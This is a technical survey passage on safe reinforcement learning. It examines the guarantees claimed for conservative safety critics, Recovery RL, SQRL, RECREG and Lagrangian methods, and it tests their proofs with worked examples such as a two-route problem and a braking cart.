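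With a model of the system, a program can check the certificate directly. The condition c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s) contains an average over next states, which the program can calculate or bound from the model. It can then test a trained network over whole regions of states instead of at sampled points. Kushwaha and Biron list this kind of formal verification among the uses of certificates in reinforcement learning. A successful check would restore the missing premise for the regions it covers, even though L is learned, because the proof requires only that the condition hold, not that L be the baseline's exact cost. Without a model, the program has to estimate the average from data, so the check is subject to the same sampling and critic errors as the training. Kushwaha and Biron also find that systems with many dimensions or incomplete observations remain the main obstacle to using certificates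 at scale.

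## Does a conservative safety critic bound the probability of failure?

It is safer for a critic to overestimate danger than to underestimate it. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, and they claim to prove an upper bound on that probability at every training iteration. Such a bound would be a per-iterate guarantee for a deep network, without the feasible baseline that Lyapunov methods need.

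The agent's only information about safety is a cost, which is 1 when a catastrophic failure occurs and ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the cost return J_C is therefore the probability that an episode ends in failure, and the limit d (χ in the paper) is the highest probability allowed. The agent learns what is dangerous by failing, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that some failures during training are unavoidable.

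### Training the critic to overestimate

The critic Q_C(s, a) estimates the probability of failure after action a in state s. Its training objective comes from conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and others published in 2020 for learning from stored data. That method pushes reward estimates down, and the safety critic reverses the sign to push failure estimates up. Training minimizes the usual Bellman error plus the term

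α · (E[Q_C(s, a)] with a from the stored data − E[Q_C(s, a)] with a from the current policy)

This raises the estimates for actions the current policy prefers and lowers them for actions common in the data. The weight α sets how strong the effect is.

For a critic stored in a table, setting the derivative to zero shows exactly how large the effect is. If π(a|s) is the policy's probability of an action and q(a|s) is the action's share of the data, then

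Q_C(s, a) = target + α · (π(a|s)/q(a|s) − 1)

where the target is the value that ordinary training would aim for. Averaged over the policy's own actions, the added amount is never negative. For a single action, however, it is negative whenever the policy takes that action less often than the data does.

Suppose the stored trips took route A 30% of the time and the current policy takes it 25% of the time. With α = 0.5, the paper's setting, the critic estimates route A's failure probability as 0.017 when the true value is 0.10, and route B's as 0.036 when the true value is 0. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 0.031 and the true value is 0.025, so the critic is conservative on average, but its estimate is higher for route B, the safe route, than for route A. If the policy takes each route exactly as often as the stored trips did, the added amount is zero and the critic isn't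 conservative.

### Filtering actions and updating the policy

During training, the program checks each action before the agent takes it. It samples an action from the policy and executes it only if

Q_C(s, a) ≤ ε, where ε = (1 − γ)(d − Ĵ)

Here Ĵ is the share of episodes in the previous round of training that ended in failure. If the estimate is above the threshold ε, the program samples another action.

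After each round, the program updates the policy much as CPO does. It looks for the policy with the highest surrogate reward that meets a KL limit of δ and the constraint

Ĵ + 1/(1 − γ) · E[Â_C(s, a)] ≤ d

where Â_C is the cost advantage according to the conservative critic. In practice, the program replaces this constraint with a penalty whose price λ it adjusts gradually. (The appendix prints the adjustment with the wrong sign, which would lower the price when the estimated cost is too high.) A line search then shortens the step up to 20 times, but it tests only the KL limit. CPO's line search also tests the surrogate cost, so CPO would reject some updates that this program accepts when λ is too low.

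### What the lemma and the theorem state

Lemma 1 concerns the surrogate cost of the new policy. It states that, with probability at least 1 − ω,

J_C(π_old) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ)

with s from the states that the old policy visits and a from the new policy. A_C is the true cost advantage under the old policy. The sampling error ζ is the gap between the measured failure rate Ĵ and the true J_C(π_old). The overestimate Δ is the average amount by which the critic's advantages exceed the true ones. The lemma limits ζ to a constant times √(log(1/ω))/N, where N is the number of samples.

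Theorem 1 adds the error term from CPO's Proposition 2, which allows for the change in the states that the agent visits:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

As before, ε_C is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage in any state. Δ is new and measures how much the critic overestimates. If Δ is large enough, the negative term cancels the positive ones, and the new policy meets the limit d exactly.

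### Checking the proof

The proof of Lemma 1 starts from the filter, which ensures that every executed action satisfies Q_C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)(d − Ĵ) if the program keeps sampling until it finds such an action. The proof then replaces Q_C with the advantage Â_C, which equals Q_C minus the average estimate in that state. This is valid if the critic's estimates are never negative, because the advantage then cannot exceed Q_C. Rearranging gives Ĵ + Â_C(s, a)/(1 − γ) ≤ d for every executed action.

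The next line averages this inequality over the new policy's actions. This step is invalid because the proof establishes the inequality only for actions that the old policy proposed and the filter accepted, and the new policy can also choose actions that the filter would have rejected. In the two-route example, an accurate critic gives route A a value of 0.10, far above any threshold the program would set with γ = 0.99 and d = 0.03. The filter therefore blocks route A on every trip, and every executed action satisfies the inequality. A new policy that takes route A with probability 0.6 still fails with probability 0.06.

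The lemma holds without the filter if the program solves the policy update exactly, because the averaged inequality is the constraint in that update. This premise fails too, because the program uses a penalty and never checks whether the constraint is satisfied.

The last step of the lemma replaces the measured failure rate with the true one, assuming that they differ only by sampling error. But the program measures Ĵ on filtered episodes, while J_C(π_old) describes the policy network without the filter. Suppose the network takes route A with probability 0.6 and the filter blocks every attempt. The measured failure rate is 0, the network's own rate is 0.06, and running more episodes won't remove the difference. With Ĵ = 0, the added risk of 0.3 × 0.10 is exactly 0.03, so the update's constraint would allow the network to move to p = 0.9, leaving the agent safe only as long as the filter works.

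Even without this mismatch, the error ζ should shrink in proportion to 1/√N, not 1/N as stated. Bharadhwaj and colleagues themselves assume the slower rate in a later proof. For 100 episodes and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of up to 0.12, which is four times a limit of 0.03.

The proof also assumes that Δ is positive. Conservative Q-learning supports this assumption when the calculations are exact, but a neural network's errors can outweigh the amount the method adds. An error that is the same for every action cancels out of Δ, so a critic that overestimates every action by 0.2 has a Δ of zero.

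Finally, the inequality behind Theorem 1 applies to discounted costs, but the paper defines J_C without discounting so that it equals the probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, an agent that fails at step 350 of every episode has a discounted cost of 0.99³⁵⁰, or just under 0.03, so it would meet a discounted limit of 0.03 even though its probability of failure is 1.

### The bound at the paper's settings

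The experiments use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, with a limit of 0.03 in the main comparison. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't work out Theorem 1 for these values, though the calculation is short.

The action threshold is largest when the previous round had no failures, at 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003. This is a hundred times stricter than the 0.03 limit for the whole episode. Suppose the safest possible policy fails in 1% of episodes, always within the first 100 steps. This policy is well within the episode limit, but its discounted failure probability from the first state is at least 0.0037, so an accurate critic would reject every action in that state.

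When the failure rate in the previous round exceeds the limit, the threshold is negative, and no estimate that is a valid probability can pass. If a round has 33 episodes or fewer, a single failure makes the next threshold negative. In the first round the program sets Ĵ equal to d, so the threshold is zero before the critic has learned anything.

The error term in Theorem 1 is about 1,400 × ε_C, the same as for CPO at these settings. For ε_C, the paper uses the trivial bound ε_C ≤ 2. The error term is then 2,800, in an inequality about a probability. To cancel it, the critic's overestimate must satisfy

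Δ > 2√(2δ) · γ/(1 − γ) ≈ 28

But the program caps the critic's output at 1, so an estimate cannot exceed the true probability by more than 1, and even two advantages cannot differ by more than 2. Advantages here are differences between probabilities, so the sharper bound ε_C ≤ 1 holds, but the required overestimate would still be 14. An overestimate of 1 would be enough only if ε_C were below about 0.07.

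The paper also gives a formula for how large α must be to produce the necessary overestimate. Without the formula's sampling terms, α must exceed 28 divided by the average of π_old/π_older − 1, where π_older is the policy one update before π_old. This average measures how much the policy changed, and the formula uses the state where it changed least. If the policy stayed the same in any state, no finite α is large enough. For a change that just reaches the KL limit of 0.01, the average is about 0.02, so α would need to be around 1,400. The experiments used 0.5. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried 0.05 and 5 and found nearly the same performance, which suggests the strength of the overestimation mattered little in their tasks.

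### The cap of 100 samples

If the critic is very conservative, or the threshold is negative, no action passes, and sampling until one does would run forever while the robot stands still. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limit the loop to 100 samples. If none passes, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated risk, even though that estimate is above the threshold.

They acknowledge in an appendix that the safety guarantee for every iteration is violated early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate. They add that the guarantee held for most of training in their experiments. That is an observation about failure rates and doesn't follow from the proof, whose first premise fails whenever the cap takes effect.

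In the main text's slightly different description of the loop, the program draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those that pass, or the lowest overall if none does. Taken literally, both rules select the lowest of the 100, so the threshold has no effect. Choosing the lowest of many estimates also favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates, a problem known as the winner's curse. With the critic that rated route A at 0.017 and route B at 0.036, the agent would take route A whenever it was among the samples, and fail in 10% of episodes.

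### Counting failures over the whole of training

Under Theorem 3, if the limit d shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the update number, the total number of failures after T steps grows no faster than √(|S||A|T). Here |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The average number of failures per step would then approach zero.

In the proof, the sampling error shrinks as the agent visits each state-action pair more often. For a robot arm with continuous positions, the agent visits each pair at most once. The arm also has infinitely many states, which makes the bound infinite.

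Even in a small finite problem, the bound tells us nothing new about the number of failures until the agent has collected a great deal of data. An agent can fail at most once per episode, so with 500-step episodes it can fail at most T/500 times in T steps. If the unstated constant in the theorem is 1, the bound is lower than T/500 only when T exceeds 250,000 × |S||A|. For a 25 × 25 grid with four moves, that is 625 million steps.

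The proof also drops the error term of Theorem 1 from the sum, which is valid only if the overestimate is large enough to cancel it. Otherwise the term adds the same amount to the bound with every update. A separate theorem on how fast the reward improves relies on the same overestimate.

### The original experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each:

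- a point robot and a car that cross a maze containing traps, and fail after spending 25 steps inside them
- a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toppling it
- the same arm pushing a block without letting it leave a marked area
- a four-legged robot that walks without falling, starting from a policy that can already stand

The experiments compared the conservative agent with four others: CPO, a trust region method with no constraint, the same method with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and an agent whose safety critic is an ensemble of 20 networks. The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and the ensemble agent also reached failure rates near zero, but much later than the conservative agent. The main text's caption gives the limit as 0.03, but the caption for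 the fuller results in the appendix gives 0.05.

Stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning, as the theory predicts. With the limit set to 0, the agents still failed quite a few times. The paper attributes this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which the theory can't account for precisely. Failure rates fell below the limits after about 500 episodes. In another test with the car, the researchers gave every method 1,000 labelled examples of safe and unsafe states before training. The conservative agent's failures dropped sharply, which fits the explanation that an untrained critic causes many of them.

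The program counted failures while the filter was active, so these results describe the policy together with its filter and provide little evidence of how often the network would fail alone. They also do not separate the effect of the conservative training from those of the filter and the penalty. Results were similar for α between 0.05 and 5, so it is unclear how much the conservatism contributed.

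### Independent tests of the critic

In *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) tested a conservative critic on ten other control tasks with nine seeds. The original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version. It kept the conservative training and the resampling of actions but used a model of the environment to help learn the policy. The experiment therefore tests the critic and the filter, but not the policy update in Theorem 1.

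Their version had fewer safety violations than CPO on six tasks and more on two, and the two tied at zero on the other two. On average it had about 60% fewer. Part of this advantage may come from the learned model, which CPO doesn't use. Their version still had 1,773 violations on one obstacle course and 2,610 on a pendulum task.

Anderson and colleagues compared both methods with their own, SPICE, which uses the learned model to check whether a safe sequence of actions exists over the next five steps. SPICE had 73% fewer violations than the conservative critic on average. The difference was largest on a task in which a car must climb a hill, where SPICE had 6 violations and the conservative critic had 2,389. Anderson and colleagues argue that a critic needs many unsafe episodes before it can recognize danger, while a one-step model needs less data. The conservative critic did better on three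 tasks, perhaps because it can predict failures more than five steps ahead.

Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) tested critics more directly in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, using two classic control problems whose safe states are known from mathematical analysis. They trained critics on the same data with the conservative rule and two others. A rule from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that calculates the states from which a system can avoid ever failing, was more accurate and needed less data. But it also used more information, because it was given the distance to the nearest unsafe state at every step, while the conservative rule uses only whether a failure has occurred.

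### How later work treats learned safety critics

Recent papers tend to claim less for such critics. *FAITH* (2026) treats an action as safe when its reachability critic predicts a value at or below zero. It describes this test as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate, because of discounting and the network's errors.

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) also distinguishes a conservative rule from a conservative critic. Its program scores a state by the safest of a limited set of sampled actions, so the state can look more dangerous than it would if all actions were considered, but never safer. This holds for any fixed critic, but it doesn't make the learned critic conservative. The paper proves that if the critic's error has a known bound, tightening the threshold by that bound prevents the error from admitting unsafe actions, but its experiments set this margin to zero. The original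 conservative critic has almost no room for such a margin, because covering any error above 0.0003 would make its threshold negative.

Other researchers have changed how the critic overestimates. For learning from stored data only, *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of actions that are known to be unsafe or are missing from the data. This targets dangerous actions more directly than comparing the policy with the data, though the requirement still applies to an average over those actions. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that conservative Q-learning reduces underestimation but produces worse policies, and instead uses the same kind of ensemble estimate as Wu and colleagues. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' estimates. It calls this a heuristic and reports the critics'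 measured errors, which were largest for a simulated running robot.

An engineer still cannot rely on a higher estimate as a probability. *EigenSafe* (2025) points out that learned safety critics are generally not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe. If a critic were calibrated, actions with an estimate of 0.03 would lead to failure about 3% of the time. Even with conservative training, the two-route critic gives an estimate of 0.017 for an action that fails 10% of the time.

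Some newer guarantees include the critic's error. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) proves that a learned safety function with an error of at most ε still satisfies a weaker safety condition. The slack in that condition is ε(1 + β)/(1 − β), where β is a design parameter below 1. At β = 0.9, the slack is 19ε.

That result needs a bound on the error, and tests on sampled cases can partly supply one. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's errors on test cases into a bound for new cases drawn in the same way. The method raises the safety threshold until, with a chosen level of confidence, at most a chosen share of the accepted states are unsafe. The guarantee covers one trained network and its policy, for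 states drawn at random from the accepted set. An agent in training changes its policy after every round, so guaranteeing every policy this way would require new tests each round.

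## Do learned recovery policies carry a guarantee?

When every action an agent samples looks too dangerous, a filter like the one in conservative safety critics can only pick the least dangerous one. A better option is a recovery policy, a second policy that takes over when the agent is at risk of failing and steers it back to safer states. If the programmer knows exactly when to switch and how to recover, the agent never fails. That knowledge isn't available when the recovery policy is learned, and the best-known method of this kind has no safety theorem.

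### Switching with exact knowledge

Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 2 metres to stop, and at any speed v it needs v²/2 metres. The cart can avoid a crash as long as it is at least that far from the wall. The states that meet this condition form a control-invariant set, which means that from every state in the set, some sequence of actions keeps the cart inside it forever. If a program lets the task policy drive until the cart reaches the edge of the set and then brakes, the cart never hits the wall. This holds even if the task policy is an untrained network or one trained to crash, because it is in control only while braking can still prevent a crash.

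*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), gives the general condition for safety. A safety filter combines a fallback policy with a monitor that tests each proposed action. The system stays safe if it starts in the fallback policy's invariant set, the filter rejects every task action that fails the test, and the fallback policy's actions pass. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the proof to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete changes of mode, again for any task controller.

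The argument requires known dynamics, or at least a known bound on disturbances. If the floor is wet and the cart brakes at only 0.8 m/s², 2 metres is too short and the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The set must also contain no state from which failure is unavoidable. Finally, the switch must happen in time. If the program checks every 0.1 seconds, the cart can pass a check at 2.1 metres and be at 1.9 metres by the next one, too close to the wall to stop.

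Borquez (2026) addresses this delay in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*. Engineers usually add a safety margin by trial and error, but Borquez calculates every state from which the worst action and disturbance could bring the system into the unsafe set before the next check, and switches to the fallback controller in those states. In a simulation with a small car, switching at the original boundary led to a collision that the earlier switch avoided. The proof covers the moment of switching, but relies on the continuous-time theory for the fallback controller's behaviour afterwards.

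These methods rule out failure altogether, which is impossible where some risk is unavoidable. Methods for uncertain environments instead accept a small probability of failure, which they have to estimate.

### How Recovery RL works

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, learn everything that the exact argument takes as known. They first collect data that deliberately includes violations, for example by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. From this data the program trains a safety critic and a recovery policy before the task policy starts learning. The critic estimates

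Q_risk(s, a) = E[ Σ γ_risk^t c_t ]

where c_t is 1 at a violation, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The estimate concerns the composite policy, meaning the task and recovery policies combined as the agent actually runs them.

At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the critic's estimate for that action is at most a threshold ε_risk, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. The task policy learns only from reward, while the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's estimate. The recovery policy does this either directly (the model-free version) or by planning with a learned model of the environment (the model-based version).

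The program also relabels actions. If the task policy proposes driving fast and the recovery policy drives slowly instead, the program stores the outcome under "fast". The task policy can then learn what happens when it makes that proposal. But the outcome came from driving slowly, so the task policy may be unsafe without its recovery policy.

Thananjeyan and colleagues claim that this design keeps the agent away from likely violations if the critic is correct and the recovery policy lowers the critic's value. They leave formal guarantees to future work, so there is no proof for the approximations to void. Their claim also requires less than the exact argument, in which the fallback action must itself pass the test. If the task policy's action has a risk of 0.9 and the recovery action a risk of 0.8, the recovery policy has lowered the value, but the agent will probably still fail.

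The critic is also unlikely to stay correct, because the program updates the task policy after every step, which changes the composite policy the critic is supposed to evaluate.

### What a discounted threshold lets through

The critic's value equals the probability of a violation only if the risk discount, γ_risk, is 1. The first navigation task in the Recovery RL experiments uses a discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. With those settings, a certain failure ten steps away has a value of 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, which is well below the threshold, so the action counts as safe.

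The cart moves 0.2 metres per step, so ten steps from the wall is 2 metres, the last point where it can stop. An exact critic with these settings would let the task policy drive on from there, because the value exceeds 0.3 only when the crash is five steps away, or about 1 metre. If the cart starts braking at that distance, it hits the wall at 1.4 m/s.

The supplement lists the settings for every task. From them one can calculate how close a certain failure must be before an exact critic triggers the recovery policy. For the model-free version, the results are:

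| Task | Risk discount | Threshold | Steps of warning before a certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 |
| Object extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Object extraction with moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Maze from images | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 |

The model-based version gives at most eight steps of warning. That may be enough for an agent that can stop or turn quickly, but the method doesn't check whether it is.

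Discounting also understates recurring risks. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of failing at every step. With a discount of 0.8, the discounted risk is 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29. At a threshold of 0.3, the agent never triggers recovery, even though it has about a 65% chance of failing within ten steps.

A discount closer to 1 would solve both problems, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high risk estimates so widely that the critic could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. They chose the discount and threshold that gave the best balance of successes and violations, so the threshold is a tuning setting rather than a limit on the probability of failure.

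### The Recovery RL experiments

The simulations cover six tasks. In three, a point moves through a plane with obstacles, and in a fourth it crosses a maze using only camera images. In the other two, a gripper must pull a red block from a group without toppling any of the blocks, and in one of them a second arm also moves through the workspace. Each method had 10 training runs per simulated task and three on a real surgical robot, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles.

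The main measure in Recovery RL is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one, over the whole of training. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on a surgical robot. Much of the advantage came from fewer violations at a similar success rate. But the ratio can also favour a less safe agent, since 899 successes and 99 violations give a ratio of 9, while 79 successes and 9 violations give 8. The count also leaves out violations in the data collected before training, which for the surgical robot occurred in 649 of 6,000 steps.

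Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method with parts removed, using the block task without the moving arm. Results were much worse when the critic and recovery policy were not pretrained, but stopping their updates during task training did less harm. Without relabelled actions, the agent rarely succeeded. Pretraining needed only about 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps to work well. On both block tasks, the model-based recovery policy did much better than the model-free one, perhaps because planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

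Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In most tasks it usually was. On the simpler block task, it was in control during 95% of violations with model-free recovery and 98% with model-based recovery. They find this encouraging because the critic's warning could be used to call a human instead. However, they count a late warning as a failure of the recovery policy, so these figures don't show whether it was poor or had too little time.

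In other tasks, the critic itself was the problem. With the moving arm, the recovery policy was active in only 55% of violations in the model-free version and 27% in the model-based one. On the surgical robot, it was active in no violations.

### SQRL's theorem and its assumptions

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar critic without a recovery policy. Its method, safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), first trains the agent where failures are harmless, such as in simulation. The agent then learns a harder task while the critic blocks actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold. The fallback is the same as in conservative safety critics.

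Unlike Recovery RL, SQRL has a theorem that every new policy during the second phase keeps the discounted probability of failure within the threshold. The proof assumes a correct critic and pretraining data that cover every state and action the agent will meet later. Srinivasan and colleagues say they don't make these assumptions in their experiments. The critic also stays fixed in the second phase, although the policy changes and, in one test, so does the friction between the robot's feet and the ground.

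Another assumption is too weak to support the result. It requires every safe state to have an action that can lead to another safe state, however unlikely that outcome is. A state can meet this requirement even if every action there fails 99% of the time. An agent that starts in such a state has no action with a failure probability below a threshold of 0.05, so the theorem's conclusion is false even with a perfect critic.

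In simulation, an agent trained with SQRL fell in about 1% of episodes while learning to cross a narrow bridge or go around it. A four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, roughly a third as often as it did without the critic. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of safety critics, SQRL's critic identified most safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Recovery RL outperformed SQRL, among other methods, in the 2020 simulations.

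### A recovery method with a theorem

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) aim to provide the guarantees that they say Recovery RL lacks. They don't discount risk, so a distant failure counts as much as an immediate one. Their critic also evaluates the backup policy instead of the composite policy, estimating the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy.

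This estimate leaves out risks the task policy takes later. RECREG therefore gives each step its own risk budget, and the budgets add up to at most the total limit. A proposed action passes only if its risk is below the current budget. According to the paper's first theorem, the agent then stays within the total limit whatever the task policy proposes, as long as the backup policy would do so if it ran alone from the start.

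As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong, because it doesn't count the backup policy's own risk. Suppose the limit is 0.10 for an episode of two steps, with a budget of 0.05 each. In the first step, every action fails with probability 0.09. This exceeds the budget, so the backup policy takes over, and it also fails with probability 0.09. In the second step, the backup policy could avoid all risk, but the task policy proposes an action that fails with probability 0.049. This is within budget, so the action is allowed. The total probability of failure is 1 − 0.91 × 0.951, or about 0.135, which is over the limit. The correct bound is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the budgets, so the theorem holds as stated if that initial risk is zero.

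The method can also be too strict. In the two-route example, it blocks route A on every trip, so the agent earns 4 instead of 5.8. The filter in conservative safety critics would also block route A every time if its critic were accurate.

If the transition probabilities are known, RECREG can calculate these risks exactly and protect the agent from the first episode. Otherwise the agent must learn them, and the guarantee begins only after enough visits to every state and action. The required number is proportional to

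(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

Here H is the number of steps within which any danger must show up, ε′ is slightly below the step budget, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is a small probability that the check is wrong. For a 25 × 25 grid with four moves, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and a limit of 0.03 spread over 100 steps, the formula requires about 7.5 trillion visits to each state and action if the unstated constant is 1.

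In small simulated problems, RECREG met its limits in almost all cases with far less data than that. On one task that required 96% safety, even the exact version was measured at 95.1%, a gap that Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to measurement error. For larger problems they use a neural network model of the environment, and their results apply only if that model is accurate enough. On a submarine video game, the deep version earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had few violations, but nobody has verified that the model is as accurate as the proof requires.

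### Learned recovery on robots

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) claims no formal guarantee. Its critic estimates both the risk of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and a recovery policy takes over if either is too high. Shithil and Liu train the recovery policy beforehand on human demonstrations, so the robot doesn't have to practise recovery near dangerous states.

In tests on a real robot arm learning to plug in a USB connector, each method ran for three sessions of three hours. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 35 for an SQRL-style critic using the same recovery policy, but that is still one every 12 minutes. With distracting objects and rearranged cables, SEVI's critic detected only 57% of unsafe attempts, compared with 51% for the SQRL-style critic. The gap was wider for safe attempts, where SEVI's critic recognized 91% and the SQRL-style critic 65%.

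*SafeExplorer* (2026) directly measures how often a recovery policy succeeds once it takes over, using one training run per setting. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, recovery succeeded from 70.4% of the states that triggered it. SafeExplorer also trains the task policy to stay where recovery tends to work, which raised the figure to 91.3%. On two other robots, recovery succeeded about 97% to 100% of the time with or without this training.

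Some researchers use learning to enlarge an existing safe set. In the quadrotor experiments of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy steered the drone back into a base set. It succeeded from 84% of the states considered, compared with 60% for a policy derived by hand, so the drone could follow its intended path more closely. Every training run was fully safe in the tests.

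*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) instead uses a simple linear backup controller. The method learns the system's dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and switches to the backup controller when the task policy could take the system out of the safe region. The proof holds for any task policy, but it assumes that the programmer already has the linear controller and a set of states within which it can keep the system.

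## What do zero duality gap and averaged policies say about the policy that is deployed?

Filters and recovery policies intervene while the agent acts. Lagrangian methods, also widely used, instead train the agent to trade reward against a weighted penalty for unsafe behavior. Two kinds of theorem support them. With the right weight, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one, and the policies produced while the weight is being learned meet the limit on unsafe behavior on average. Neither result implies that any single policy from training is within the limit.

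### Turning the limit into a price

The Lagrangian subtracts a multiple of the excess cost from the reward:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty for each unit of cost. For a fixed λ, finding the policy with the highest L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc at each step, so any standard training method will work. D(λ) is this highest value of L. It is never below the best constrained reward, because a policy within the limit has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, which makes its L at least as high as its reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ), and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the best constrained reward.

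For the two routes, the Lagrangian is

L = 4 + 6p − λ(0.10p − 0.03) = 4 + 0.03λ + (6 − 0.10λ)p

If λ is below 60, the last term is positive and the best response is always to take route A, which gives D(λ) = 10 − 0.07λ. If λ is above 60, the best response is always to take route B, and D(λ) = 4 + 0.03λ. The two lines meet at λ = 60, where both equal 5.8. The best constrained reward is also 5.8, so the duality gap is zero.

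Theorems of this kind usually assume Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. The condition keeps the best multiplier finite. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) bounds this multiplier by the reward lost by switching from the best policy to the strictly safe one, divided by how far the safe policy's cost is below the limit. In the two-route example, always taking B keeps the cost 0.03 below the limit, so the bound is (5.8 − 4)/0.03 = 60, which is exactly the best multiplier.

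### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero for any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs that meets Slater's condition, even with continuous states and actions. Zero gaps are typical of convex problems, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. For example, suppose again that on route A the agent can drive slowly, which never fails, or fast, which fails half the time. One policy always takes route A and drives slowly. Another always takes route B, but would drive fast if it were on route A. Neither ever fails. But a policy that averages their action probabilities in every state takes route A half the time and drives fast on half of those trips, so it fails with probability 0.125.

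The problem becomes convex when the visit counts x(s, a) from the linear program replace the action probabilities. If the agent tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the two policies, its expected visit counts are the average of theirs. A single policy that takes route A half the time and always drives slowly has the same counts. Every mixture has a single policy with matching counts, and reward and cost are linear in the counts.

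Paternain and colleagues then treat the best reward as a function of the limit. Mixing the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that meets the average limit and earns the average reward, so the function is concave. Together with Slater's condition, concavity makes the gap zero. For the two routes, the best reward is 4 + 60d for any limit d up to 0.10. The slope, 60, is the best multiplier, so each additional 0.01 of permitted failure probability raises the best reward by 0.6.

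The argument fails if the agent may not randomize. With only the two fixed choices, the best reward stays at 4 until the limit reaches 0.10 and then jumps to 10, so it is not a concave function of the limit. Banning randomization doesn't change the dual value, because one of the fixed choices already maximizes the Lagrangian for every multiplier. At d = 0.03 the dual value is therefore still 5.8, while the best feasible reward is 4, which leaves a duality gap of 1.8.

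### The extra error of a parametrized policy

A network can't represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies ε-universal if, for every policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ by a total of at most ε in each state. They state that restricting the agent to such a family lowers the dual value by at most

(B₀ + λ_ε · B) · ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B bound the reward and cost of a single step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. (With several constraints, it is the sum of the multipliers.)

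The formula appears to lack a second factor of 1/(1 − γ). The paper's lemma bounds the change in the agent's visit shares by ε/(1 − γ), and converting shares into a discounted return multiplies by 1/(1 − γ) again. For example, a robot earns 1 per step until it falls, and one of its two actions makes it fall for good. With γ = 0.99, a robot that never takes this action earns a discounted return of 100. If the network can't reduce the action's probability below 0.0005, then ε = 0.001 and the return drops to 95.3. When the cost limit has no effect, this loss of 4.7 exceeds the printed bound of 0.1 but not the corrected bound of 10.

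A large multiplier can make this bound vacuous. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step and λ_ε is 60, the corrected bound for the same ε and γ is 610, but no policy can have a return above 100.

The premise that the policy network is universal is also doubtful for common networks. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they are not necessarily universal. A robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or the right needs a steering distribution with two peaks. A single bell curve wide enough to cover both sides puts most of its probability on driving straight ahead.

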